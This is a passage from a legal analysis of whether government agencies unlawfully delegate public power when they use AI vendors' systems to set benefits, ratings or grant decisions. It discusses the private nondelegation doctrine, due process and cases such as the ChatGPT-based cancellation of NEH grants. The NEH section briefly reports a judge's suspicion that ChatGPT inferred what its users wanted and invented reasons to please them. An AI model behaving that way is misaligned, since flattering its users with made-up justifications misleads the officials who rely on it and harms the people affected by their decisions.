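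A third petition concerns the Appointments Clause. Gulf Coast Racing, a company in the Texas litigation, argued that the Authority's directors wield federal power and must be appointed like federal officers. The Fifth Circuit disagreed because the Authority is private under the *Lebron* test. Its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the Act, and the government appoints none of its directors. The court declined to follow the Justice Department's 2007 opinion that contractors can fall under the clause, saying only the Supreme Court could adopt that approach. Berry (2026) was still defending Gulf Coast's position in December, in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*.

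The Fifth Circuit's ruling makes the Appointments Clause almost useless for challenging the government's use of an ordinary AI vendor. It also makes the private nondelegation doctrine more important. Duncan relied on that doctrine to answer the worry that Congress could escape the clause by giving federal power to an existing private company.

### When a later reversal comes too late

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took a narrower approach to review that comes after a decision takes effect in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA had accused Alpine, a brokerage firm, of breaking an order to stop certain practices, and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Almost every firm that deals in securities with the public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion would have forced Alpine out of the business. The SEC could review an expulsion from scratch, but only after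 it had taken effect.

The court held that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that this violated the private nondelegation doctrine. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting review had run out. FINRA could continue its hearing, because Alpine had not shown that the hearing itself would cause irreparable harm. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether FINRA's enforcement system as a whole is constitutional.

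The timing of review matters in *Alpine* because a firm that has closed and lost its customers gains little if the SEC later says it should have stayed open, whereas an agency can repay a fine. Government benefits differ in the same way. If an AI system wrongly cuts a cash payment, the agency can send the money later, although the person may have gone without food or fallen behind on rent. If the system wrongly cuts home care for several months, the agency can't later provide the baths and meals the person missed.

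### Review by a senior official

The Supreme Court has used similar reasoning about decision-makers inside the government. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned administrative patent judges, who can rule that the Patent Office should not have granted a patent. The secretary of commerce had appointed them, and no senior executive official could review their rulings. The Court held that only officers whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms may have such unreviewable power. It therefore let the office's director, who is such an officer, review the judges' rulings. The director must be free to review any ruling but does not have to review them all.

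*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) concerned a panel of 16 volunteer experts on preventive medicine. Most health insurers must pay in full for the services the panel recommends most strongly. Congress had said that the panel should be independent, but the Supreme Court held that the secretary of health could dismiss its members at will and could block a recommendation during the year or more before insurers had to follow it. The members were therefore inferior officers, whom the secretary could lawfully appoint.

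Neither case was about a private party, so neither settles what an AI vendor may do. They do show that, in more than one area of law, the Court treats authority as real even when it goes unused. Who holds that authority also matters under these cases. A federal caseworker's power to change an AI system's proposal would satisfy the reasoning in *Arthrex* only if superiors could correct the caseworker, in a chain leading up to a properly appointed officer.

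The experts also make their recommendations one at a time, and the secretary has a year to consider each. Officials who deal with thousands of AI-generated proposals a month have the same legal power but far less time to review each one. In the patent and health cases, the Court did not have to consider whether a heavy workload could make the power to review meaningless.

### A broader test in Texas

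State courts can ask for more. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that gave a private foundation power over cotton growers. The foundation ran programmes to wipe out the boll weevil, an insect that destroys cotton, and charged growers for them. Growers who did not pay risked penalties and the destruction of their crops. The court thought private delegations more worrying than delegations to agencies, and it set out eight questions for judging them:

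1. Can a state agency or another branch of state government meaningfully review what the private party does?
2. Do the people affected have adequate representation in its decisions?
3. Does it only make rules, or does it also apply the law to individuals?
4. Does it have a financial or personal interest that may conflict with its public role?
5. Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties?
6. Is its power narrow in duration, extent and subject?
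7. Does it have special qualifications or training for the task?
8. Has the legislature given it adequate standards to follow?

No single answer decides a case. State tests like this one matter for a state body such as the home-care agency, although Texas's test binds only Texas. Suppose the agency were in Texas and a court treated the vendor as holding delegated power. The vendor's technical skill and lack of criminal powers would count in the agency's favour. The agency's case would be weaker because the system applies the law to individuals and disabled people have no say in its design. The court would probably give the first question the most attention, and claimants could use the word "meaningfully" to argue that a caseworker who never departs from the system's figures is not reviewing them. That argument is much harder to make in federal court after *Consumers' Research*.

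### What the cases have in common

The table compares the main arrangements. The patent judges and health experts are part of the government, but the same questions apply to the officials above them.

| Arrangement | Could the public body reject or change the output? | On policy as well as legality? | Before effect? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal wages and hours (1936) | No | No | No | Struck down |
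| Coal prices (1940) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Upheld |
| Texas cotton programme (1997) | Very little | Very little | Very little | Struck down under state law |
| Patent judges' rulings (2021) | No | No | No | Invalid until the Court let the director review them |
| Horseracing rules, original Act (2022) | It could reject them | No | Yes | Struck down by the Fifth Circuit |
| Horseracing rules, amended Act (2023–2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the FTC acts in time | Upheld by the Fifth and Sixth Circuits |
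| FINRA expulsions (2024) | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked until the SEC can review them |
| Telecommunications figures (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Upheld |
| Health experts' recommendations (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Upheld |
| Horseracing penalties (2025–2026) | Yes | Yes | No, unless officials grant a stay | Upheld by the Sixth Circuit, struck down by the Fifth |
| Horseracing lawsuits (2025–2026) | Not under the current rules | No | No | Upheld by the Sixth Circuit, struck down by the Fifth |

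The federal cases support this test: a private party is subordinate if a public official can reject or change its output before it binds anyone, whether because the output is unlawful or because the official disagrees with it. The official does not have to use this power often. An arrangement that meets the test is very likely to survive a private nondelegation challenge, though it may still violate due process.

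Courts have sometimes upheld arrangements that fail the test. In the 1908 railway case, the Court upheld a law that required a federal commission to adopt a private association's standard, and the Sixth Circuit accepts review that comes after a decision takes effect, at least against a facial challenge. But a government that relies on either precedent takes a risk, especially if its decisions cause harm that a later reversal cannot repair.

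## Is an AI system a delegate or only a tool?

An agency accused of private delegation can answer that it merely bought software and delegated nothing. If a court agrees, the amount of supervision doesn't matter, since the doctrine covers only private parties who share in exercising public power. The software's vendor can be such a party, although the software itself can't. A vendor shares in public power if it settles questions that the law left to the agency and no official considers those questions before the answers affect people. The arrangement may still be lawful if a court finds that the vendor was subordinate to the agency.

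### The argument that it is a tool

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argue that an agency can use machine learning without giving away its power. They treat a system that supports an official's judgment like any other research. Their harder case is a system that determines the outcome, such as one that automatically orders a pipeline to shut down when it forecasts a heightened risk.

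They think that even this would usually be constitutional. Machine learning needs an objective function, which is a mathematical statement of what the system should maximise or minimise. Courts have accepted an instruction to act in the "public interest" as an intelligible principle, so a goal precise enough for a computer to pursue should easily satisfy the public nondelegation doctrine. They give three reasons why the private doctrine should not stand in the way either:

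- An algorithm has no interests of its own. The coal producers of 1936 could use their power against competitors, whereas an algorithm pursues whatever goal officials give it.
- Officials keep ultimate control, because they can reject a result, alter the algorithm or switch it off.
- An algorithm works like a measuring instrument. Food regulators who use a thermometer to decide how cold to keep fish have not delegated anything to the thermometer.

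A federal appeals court reasoned in a similar way about a private company in *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004). The FCC limits how many radio stations one company may own in a local market, and it relied on audience measurements from Arbitron, a research firm. The court found no improper delegation because the FCC remained the "sole arbiter" of whether a combination of stations served the public interest.

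Calculators and statistical tables fit the argument even better. A calculator gives the same total whoever made it, and an official can check the sum by hand. A table of life expectancies involves more judgment, because someone chose which people to count. But an official can read the whole table, and it stays the same until the agency adopts a new one.

The argument depends on authorised officials specifying the algorithm's goal, a condition that Coglianese and Lehr state themselves. An agency that builds its own system can meet this condition, but one that subscribes to a finished product may never have seen the goal.

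The thermometer is also a poor comparison for a system that proposes care hours. Fish has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, so an inspector can catch a faulty thermometer by checking it against another one. No instrument can measure how many hours of help a disabled person should get, because the answer depends partly on how much the state is willing to provide.

Later cases have weakened the point about control. Coglianese and Lehr accept that officials may be unable to check a very fast system before it acts, but they think the power to change it afterwards would usually be enough. The D.C. Circuit in *Alpine* and the Fifth Circuit in the horseracing case have since found that, for some decisions, review after they take effect is not enough. Coglianese and Lehr's argument is stronger where an official must approve each output first, as the FCC did in *Consumers' Research*.

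### How a vendor can make policy

Mulligan and Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that the people who design a machine-learning system make policy, which agencies acquire along with the product. One of the designers' policy choices is the target variable, which is what the system learns to predict. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but nobody has complete records of who commits crimes, so developers use arrests instead. Because police have historically watched some communities more closely than others, a system that predicts arrests well will overstate the risk that people from those communities pose.

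Another choice is the threshold at which a system reports a result. Amazon's face-recognition software, Rekognition, had a default confidence threshold of 80%. When researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union tested it at that setting, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrests. Amazon's own documentation recommended 99% for many police uses. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones, and no one can determine from data alone which error is worse.

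Designers also make assumptions about normal behaviour. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery shops that served East African Muslims from accepting food stamps, because a computer system had flagged their sales as likely fraud. The suspicious signs included large purchases minutes apart and payments in whole dollars. A newspaper reporter found innocent explanations. Many customers lacked transport, so they bought in bulk on a few trips, often in groups, and they ordered meat by the dollar instead of by the pound. Mulligan and Bamberger regard applying one model of fraud to every community as a policy decision.

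Agencies normally make policy under procedures that require reasons and often public comment. Purchasing rules have other aims, such as a good price and fair competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested records about six algorithmic programmes from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied the algorithm and details of its development. Documents from most agencies showed that the agencies themselves had no access to the algorithm.

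An agency could reply that it adopted the vendor's choices as its own when it bought the product. That argument is reasonable for a setting that officials knew about and could change, such as Rekognition's threshold. It is much less convincing for a choice the vendor kept secret, because nobody at the agency could disagree with it.

Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat these choices as policymaking under ordinary administrative law, with expert advice, public involvement and stated reasons. Their proposal does not rely on a court finding an unconstitutional delegation, but their evidence matters to the constitutional question because it identifies decisions that a vendor may have made in the agency's place.

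### One choice in the home-care system

Suppose ten people's files look identical to the home-care system. The files leave things out, and an experienced assessor who spent a day with each person would award them different amounts: 14, 16, 17, 18, 20, 20, 22, 24, 27 and 32 hours a week. The system must propose the same number for all ten, so it will be wrong for most of them. Its developer has to decide how serious it is to propose too few hours compared with too many.

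The system tries each possible number of hours, adds up the penalties for the errors, and picks the number with the lowest total. Suppose each hour too few adds three points and each hour too many adds one. A proposal of 24 hours would give seven people a combined 41 hours too many, for 41 points, and leave two people a combined 11 hours short, for 33 points. The total of 74 is the lowest possible. In general, if an hour too few adds *u* points and an hour too many adds *o*, the best proposal is the lowest number that covers at least *u*/(*u* + *o*) of the people. Here that is three-quarters, so the proposal must cover eight of the ten people.

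Different penalties produce very different awards:

| Penalty | Proposal for each person | People who get too few hours | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour too many counts three times as much | 17 hours | 7 | 170 hours |
| Both errors count equally | 20 hours | 4 | 200 hours |
| An hour too few counts three times as much | 24 hours | 2 | 240 hours |

The system would be working as designed in all three cases. A statute that promises "necessary" care does not specify which penalty to use. If the gap between 17 and 24 hours were typical of all 24,000 people in the programme, the choice would affect 168,000 hours of care a week. Legislators would normally debate a choice of that size, but in a system the agency has bought, an engineer might make it in one line of code or leave the software's default in place without thinking about it.

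A caseworker who sees a proposal of 17 hours cannot tell which penalty produced it. Caseworkers weigh the same errors when they work without software, and some are more generous than others. Coglianese and Lai's *Assessing Automated Administration* points out that human administrators are prone to error and bias, and advises agencies to ask whether an AI tool would do better than their existing process. A system might well treat people more consistently. But caseworkers are public employees, and the agency can tell them to be more generous. It can make the system more generous only if it knows about the penalty and has the power to change it. If the agency chose the penalty and wrote it into the contract, the vendor would be carrying out the state's policy on this point.

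### Why the delegate would be the vendor

In *Privatizing Sentencing*, Nishi applies the private delegation cases to risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will offend again. About 20 states were using these scores in sentencing by 2014, and Kentucky requires judges to consider them. Other scholars had asked whether a government may delegate decisions to an algorithm. Nishi focuses on the algorithm's developers, who decide whether offending again means an arrest or a conviction, whether to look one year ahead or ten, and what score counts as high risk.

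This is the better way to put the question, because a program cannot hold an office, answer to voters or be a defendant in court. It also undermines Coglianese and Lehr's first argument, since the company that designs an algorithm has interests even if the algorithm has none.

A risk score can have a large effect on a defendant's sentence. Paul Zilly, a defendant in Wisconsin, agreed with prosecutors to serve a year in jail for theft. After seeing Zilly's risk score, the judge rejected the deal and imposed two years in prison. The judge later reduced the sentence, and said the original sentence would probably have been 18 months without the score.

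Nishi reads the cases as mainly requiring the government to oversee the private party and limit its conflicts of interest. Judges may depart from a risk score, but Nishi thinks they know too little about how developers produce it to exercise real oversight. Nishi also cites *General Electric v. New York State Department of Labor* (1991), which is especially useful to people challenging a state agency. The law in that case had the department set wage rates based on private bargaining agreements. According to Nishi, the federal appeals court found an unconstitutional delegation because the department had discretion but did not use it in practice.

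Nishi concedes that a court is unlikely to strike down risk scores as an improper delegation, and proposes new legislation instead. That seems right, especially since Wisconsin's highest court had allowed judges to consider the scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). People who challenged the home-care system would have a better argument, because that system proposes the award itself, while a risk score is one of several things a judge considers before choosing a sentence.

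### Treating the vendor as a state actor

Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, want people to be able to sue vendors for violating their constitutional rights. A federal statute allows such suits against those who act under the authority of state law. Courts have generally used three tests to decide whether a private company does so:

- Does the company perform a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed?
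- Did the state compel or significantly encourage what the company did?
- Do the company and public officials work so closely together that they are joint participants?

Crawford and Schultz think that when a vendor's system takes on part of an official's decision, the vendor resembles the private doctor in *West v. Atkins* (1988) more than a company that sells the state a hammer. The hammer seller is not a state actor, but the Supreme Court held that the doctor, who treated prisoners under contract, was one, because the state had a constitutional duty to provide medical care and had passed that duty to him. A federal court in Michigan let claims proceed against two vendors of a system for detecting unemployment fraud, though at an early stage, when it had to assume that the claimants' facts were true.

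Suing the vendor could help when a government agency doesn't understand the software it uses. In Houston, for example, teachers challenged software that rated their performance, and no employee of the school district could explain how it worked. A court can more easily order a company to disclose or repair its system if the company is a party to the case.

Winning such a case would still be difficult. The Supreme Court has said that very few functions are exclusively governmental. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), it also held that nursing homes were not state actors when they moved or discharged patients. Doctors recorded their assessments on a form the state had devised, but they made the decisions themselves. At the home-care agency the roles are reversed, because a private company supplies the form and a public official makes the decision. The vendor could argue that it only supplies a form,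 although that would be less convincing when the form arrives with the number of hours already filled in.

A claim against the vendor as a state actor may also need different evidence from a private delegation claim, because claimants using the compulsion test try to show that the state directed the vendor, while those alleging private delegation try to show that it did not. Even if the vendor had to respect due process, it might keep more power over care awards than the Constitution allows.

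### General-purpose models

It is harder to call the maker of a general-purpose model a delegate. If the home-care agency used a commercial language model to propose hours, the model's maker might never have considered how much care people should get. Crawford and Schultz say their argument about public functions would not cover general-purpose AI.

A court would then have to look at whoever adapted the model to the programme. A reseller that instructed the model to propose the lower figure in doubtful cases would be making policy about home care, even if it had not trained the model. If the agency's own staff wrote that instruction, the policy would be the state's.

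The maker's lack of interest in the programme is only a partial defence, because the maker could change care awards by accident when it revises a general-purpose model. The American Medical Association could do the same by revising its definition of impairment, if a benefits law relied on whichever definition was current.

Officials could at least read the association's definition. With a general-purpose model, perhaps nobody has decided how much weight to give each of a person's difficulties. This weakens a delegation claim, because no private party made the decision, but it strengthens a due process claim, because nobody can explain why the person got 17 hours.

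### Two limits on federal agencies

A federal agency that relies on a vendor could lose in court even if it has not violated the Constitution. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC*, the D.C. Circuit (2004) considered a law that told the FCC to decide which parts of a network an established telephone company had to share with competitors. The FCC had let state regulators decide much of this, market by market. Stephenson (2023) notes that the law did not explicitly allow or prohibit this.

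The court held that an agency may normally pass its decision-making power to its own subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress has authorised it. Delegating to outsiders makes it harder to hold the agency accountable, and they may pursue different goals. The rule applies to private companies as well as to state regulators. It still leaves an agency three ways to involve outsiders:

- It can make a permit depend on someone else's approval, such as a town's, if there is a reasonable connection.
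- It can have an outsider collect facts.
- It can take advice, provided that it makes the final decision itself.

The D.C. Circuit warned that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions and call them advice, or rely on vague claims that it has the final say. The FCC's scheme failed because state regulators were making important judgments, and nobody could be sure whether or when the FCC would review them.

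A federal disability agency could therefore hire a vendor to summarise medical records, and could probably ask it to recommend awards. The agency's legal position would be weaker if its staff approved every recommendation without reading it. *Consumers' Research* may have softened the rule against rubber-stamping, since the Supreme Court did not object to how readily the FCC gave its approval. But that was a constitutional ruling, and the 2004 decision is about what an agency may do under its statute.

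Coglianese and Lehr think an agency does not give away its statutory power by relying on machine learning, because officials can override an algorithm just as they can overrule an aide. This is true of software the agency controls, but a vendor is an outsider. They also expected courts to defer to an agency's view that an unclear statute allowed it to use machine learning. But the D.C. Circuit had already refused to defer to the FCC on whether the agency could pass power to outsiders, and the Supreme Court later ended this kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

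The other limit is a ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions, which are so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. The definition in the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 includes value judgments about "monetary transactions and entitlements" but normally excludes gathering information and advising officials. In 2011, OMB's procurement office added in guidance that a contractor's work can be so extensive, or so close to the final product, that the contractor effectively makes the decision for the official.

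These rules would usually allow a vendor's system to recommend disability awards, but they would be a serious obstacle to a system that issued awards based on the vendor's own value judgments. If the vendor ran the system and chose its settings, the agency would find it hard to argue that it had only bought equipment and that no contractor was performing the function.

A person who loses benefits would struggle to enforce the ban because few people can challenge federal contracts. The regulations may also change. They have long been part of the federal purchasing rules on acquisition planning, which regulators proposed to rewrite in June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FAR Council Launches “Revolutionary” Overhaul* (2026). The definition in the 1998 Act will remain unless Congress changes it.

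### How to tell a tool from a delegate

Six questions help to distinguish a vendor that supplies a tool from one that exercises public power:

1. Does a statute or an agency rule already determine the answer? If it does, any competent vendor's software should give the same result, as any calculator would.
2. Who settled the questions that the law left open, such as what to predict and which errors are worse? The choices belong to the agency if officials made them or knowingly accepted them.
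3. Can officials check the output against something outside the system, as they could check a thermometer?
4. What happens if no official acts on the output? A vendor has more power if its figure takes effect automatically than if an official must make a separate decision.
5. Did the vendor build or adapt the system for this programme?
6. Can the vendor change its answers to the open questions without the agency's consent?

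The second question matters most. A fully automatic system can still be a tool if it only applies a statutory formula. But a system that only makes recommendations can lead officials to apply a vendor's policy in thousands of awards without knowing it.

The home-care vendor looks like a delegate on all six questions if it chose the penalties for errors itself. The law does not set anyone's hours, and officials have no independent measure to check them against. The vendor's figure stands unless a caseworker changes it. The vendor also built the system for this kind of decision and can revise it while it is in use. The vendor would be supplying a tool if it only added up the hours caseworkers awarded.

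## What have courts held about government algorithms so far?

Claimants have won most of the best-known American cases about government algorithms, but none of the rulings described here rests on the private nondelegation doctrine. Judges have asked whether the agency followed rulemaking procedures, warned people before acting, gave them reasons they could contest, and had legal authority to act. A court can usually answer those questions without deciding how much power the vendor holds.

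Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026), in *United States*, report that no federal statute defines automated administrative decisions or sets out a general legal basis for them. Claimants therefore rely on older law. Most of the older cases concern fixed formulas or statistical models simpler than today's AI.

### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas assessed disabled people and used their own judgment to set weekly hours of home care. The state's Department of Human Services then gave the task to an algorithm, which sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire and assigned each group a number of hours. Nurses could not override the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

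The Regulatory Review recounts that the algorithm reduced an amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems". It also reports that nearly half of the recipients of Arkansas Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, were left worse off. That can only be true of the home-care programme, since the algorithm didn't apply to the rest of Medicaid. The litigation also exposed mistakes in the vendor's software, including in how it handled cerebral palsy, that had given hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours.

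The claimants won on a simpler argument about public notice. Arkansas law requires agencies to tell the public about a proposed rule and invite comments. The department had published a notice, but it did not explain that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the new method because the claimants would probably succeed on this argument. A trial judge made the ban permanent in 2018, and neither court had to decide whether the algorithm worked well.

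A federal court in Idaho did examine the quality of a formula, which the state used to set annual care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Many budgets fell sharply without an explanation. When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked how the formula worked, the state at first called it a trade secret. The lawyers obtained it through the lawsuit and found that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and gaps, then built the formula from the rest.

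The court ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. It also found the state's notices and appeals inadequate, because people could not challenge a budget without knowing how it was calculated. The state had to fix the formula, test it regularly and explain its decisions better, and it settled the case the following year.

*K.W.* is the more useful precedent for someone whose care hours an AI system has reduced, because a state cannot satisfy it just by publishing a better notice. The agency would have to show that the system is accurate enough to rely on and tell each person why their hours changed. But Idaho's formula was short enough for an expert to analyze directly. An expert would learn much less from a large model's weights, and would have to test how the model's proposals changed with the facts in the file.

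### Trade secrets in Houston and Wisconsin

Vendors often refuse to reveal how their systems work because competitors could copy them. Two courts considered such refusals within a year of each other and reached different results, though both let the vendor keep its secret.

Houston's school district rated teachers using a private company's software, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores. The district wanted to dismiss most of the teachers the software rated ineffective. The company, SAS, would not disclose its source code, and an expert for the teachers' union could not reproduce the ratings from the information available. The district could not easily correct a single rating either, because the software compared teachers with one another and changing one rating could alter the others.

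In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. Teachers with a protected interest in their jobs must have a real chance to show that the reasons for dismissing them are mistaken, and these teachers had no way to check for mistakes. The court did not order SAS, the company that owned the algorithm, to reveal anything. It reasoned that when a public body bases such decisions on a secret algorithm, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

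The court rejected the teachers' separate argument that the ratings were too irrational to use at all, because even a crude measure of teaching can be rational. The case never reached trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over ratings those teachers could not verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees.

The Wisconsin case concerned Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing Loomis to six years in prison, the judge saw a report with high risk scores from COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe. Northpointe would not disclose how the program weighed the facts it used. Loomis argued that this violated due process, but he did not raise the delegation argument that Nishi has since made about risk scores.

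Wisconsin's highest court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Loomis could check the facts that went into his COMPAS score, many of which came from public records or his own answers. The trial judge had also given other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed the same one without the score. The court ruled, however, that judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that each report must carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have found it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.

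The scores' different roles help explain the different outcomes. A Houston teacher could lose their job based on the ratings alone, whereas the COMPAS score was one of several items before a judge who had independent reasons for the sentence. Judges still face a difficult task under *Loomis*, because a warning that a method is secret does not help them decide how much weight to give its results.

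A home-care agency whose caseworkers usually accepted the hours proposed by a vendor's model would be closer to Houston's position. The vendor could still protect its model, but the state might have to stop using it to reduce anyone's care.

### Penalties in Michigan and lost coverage in Tennessee

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. One of its methods was to spread a person's earnings evenly over several months, so someone who worked for part of that time and then honestly claimed benefits could appear to have hidden income. The system sent questions to online accounts that many people had stopped checking, and treated silence as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

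The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement and found 93% were wrong. In a second group of about 31,000 cases, in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong, which is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. Human involvement seems to have helped, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The courts found a constitutional problem regardless of those figures, because the state had taken people's money before giving them a proper chance to respond. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the Sixth Circuit held that agency officials were not immune from the claimants' due process suit. The Michigan Supreme Court went further in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) and let people seek damages from the state itself for due process violations under the state constitution. The state settled that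 case for $20 million.

In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a dispute over Medicaid eligibility in Tennessee, a federal court ruled after a trial that the state had violated Medicaid law, due process and the rights of disabled people. The judge wrote that getting coverage should not take "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering". The consulting firm Deloitte had built the state's eligibility system at a cost of more than $400 million. The system applied programmed rules and did not learn from data. It sometimes attached the wrong household details to a person's file or failed to check every category under which someone might qualify.

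Private companies built much of the technology in both states, but the money in Michigan came from the state, and Deloitte was not a defendant in the Tennessee case. The claims against two vendors in Michigan survived only an early challenge, and none of the cases described here ended with a judgment that the vendor had violated someone's constitutional rights.

Claimants have had little need for such a judgment when they could sue the agency. It would matter more if the state were immune from claims for money, or if only the vendor could repair the system. A vendor may also have less reason to test its product carefully if its government customers pay for the product's mistakes and its contract doesn't require it to reimburse them.

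### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A federal judge in New York has since ruled on the use of a general-purpose language model. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to scholars, museums and other groups, worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) declared the cancellations unlawful on 7 May 2026.

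NEH staff first rated grants for their links to subjects that President Trump had told agencies to stop funding, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit created to cut spending, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked as unrelated to these subjects.

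Fox submitted short descriptions of the grants to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required each answer to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters. He did not define DEI or know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT linked DEI to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and a history of how plastics companies influenced city building codes. It also labelled a plan to preserve old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra as DEI, with the explanation that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. McMahon found that 1,057 grants were cancelled solely because the review had linked them to DEI.

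She suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what its users wanted and invented reasons to please them. That is possible, but the question alone may explain the answers, since almost any project about history or culture relates "at all" to an undefined term.

The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had sorted the grants. McMahon rejected this argument outright, calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox described the answers as an intermediate step, but the government could not identify any grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

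This part of the ruling should help anyone who challenges an AI-based decision, because an agency cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its software. It also spared the claimants from having to find out how ChatGPT had reached its answers. The government had cancelled grants for their perceived viewpoint, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech whether or not ChatGPT had labelled them correctly. The judge also found an equal protection violation. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* notes that DOGE had also searched grant descriptions for words such as "Tribal", "Immigrant" and "Gay", but not for "white" or "heterosexual".

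OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a defendant, and the judge did not consider whether it had exercised public power. The argument that it had would have been weak, because DOGE set the purpose and wrote the question, although it left the model to interpret the most important word.

### An official who only lent a signature

The third ground of the NEH ruling comes closest to a delegation claim. Congress authorized the agency's chair, who must normally hear from a council of 26 private citizens first, to award grants. DOGE had no statutory power over them. McMahon therefore held that the cancellations were *ultra vires*, or beyond the powers of the people who made them. Courts rarely accept this argument, which requires a plain violation of the limits Congress set and no other adequate way to have the decision reviewed.

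The government replied that Michael McDonald, the acting chair, had made the final decision, and his name was on the letters. But DOGE staff had written the letters, typed his signature and sent them from addresses outside the agency. McMahon called the signature "a fig leaf". McDonald had asked Fox to spare grants whose stated link to DEI made no sense, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT.

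Past chairs of the agency had accepted the private council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trusted the expert reviews behind them, and the judge did not treat this as a problem. Those chairs could still refuse a recommendation, whereas McDonald could not, or at least DOGE ignored him when he tried. This fits *Consumers' Research*, which also depended on the power to refuse.

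McDonald also could not explain why some grants had survived and similar ones had not, and the judge took this as evidence that he had no meaningful authority. A person challenging an AI system could make the same argument about an official who signs its results without being able to explain them. The comparison has limits, because DOGE is part of the government and had overruled McDonald openly. A vendor does not normally overrule anyone, and a caseworker who accepts its figure may agree with it.

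The court ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from using them as a reason to spend the money elsewhere. It did not order the government to pay, so grant holders may need a separate case to recover what they are owed. The ruling may not be final. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, the case is before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

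### Finding out that an agency used AI

People cannot challenge the use of an algorithm if they don't know it was used. The letters to NEH grant holders cited new priorities and did not mention ChatGPT. The government's first record of the decision, as given to the court, contained 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI or keyword searches. After the judge ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more, including the spreadsheets with ChatGPT's answers.

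A court reviewing a federal agency's decision is supposed to see everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. On that principle, the record of an AI-assisted decision should include the instructions given to the system and its output. A vendor that hosts the system may hold part of that record, such as its default instructions and the exact version used. If the agency has no right to obtain this material, it may be unable to give the court a complete record.

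### Can a court review the reasons for an AI-based decision?

The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious". Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for what it did. It may not rely on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider, or ignore an important part of the problem.

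Salem argues in The Regulatory Review that agencies that rely on AI may be unable to show that they have met this standard. Nobody can be sure which factors a model used, and if it used an improper one, so did the agency that followed its recommendation. Asking the model to explain its answer does not solve the problem, because the explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. Courts already distrust officials who give a false reason for a decision, but an official who repeats a model's false explanation may sincerely believe it.

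Salem thinks buying the model from a company makes this worse, because the agency may not know what data the company trained it on. Large language models learn partly from social media, where people post racist remarks that no official could lawfully use as a reason for a decision. Salem cites Amazon's recruitment tool to show how such influences can persist. The tool had learned mostly from men's applications, and it marked down applications containing the word "women's". Amazon tried to correct it but abandoned the project because it could not be sure that the tool had no other biases.

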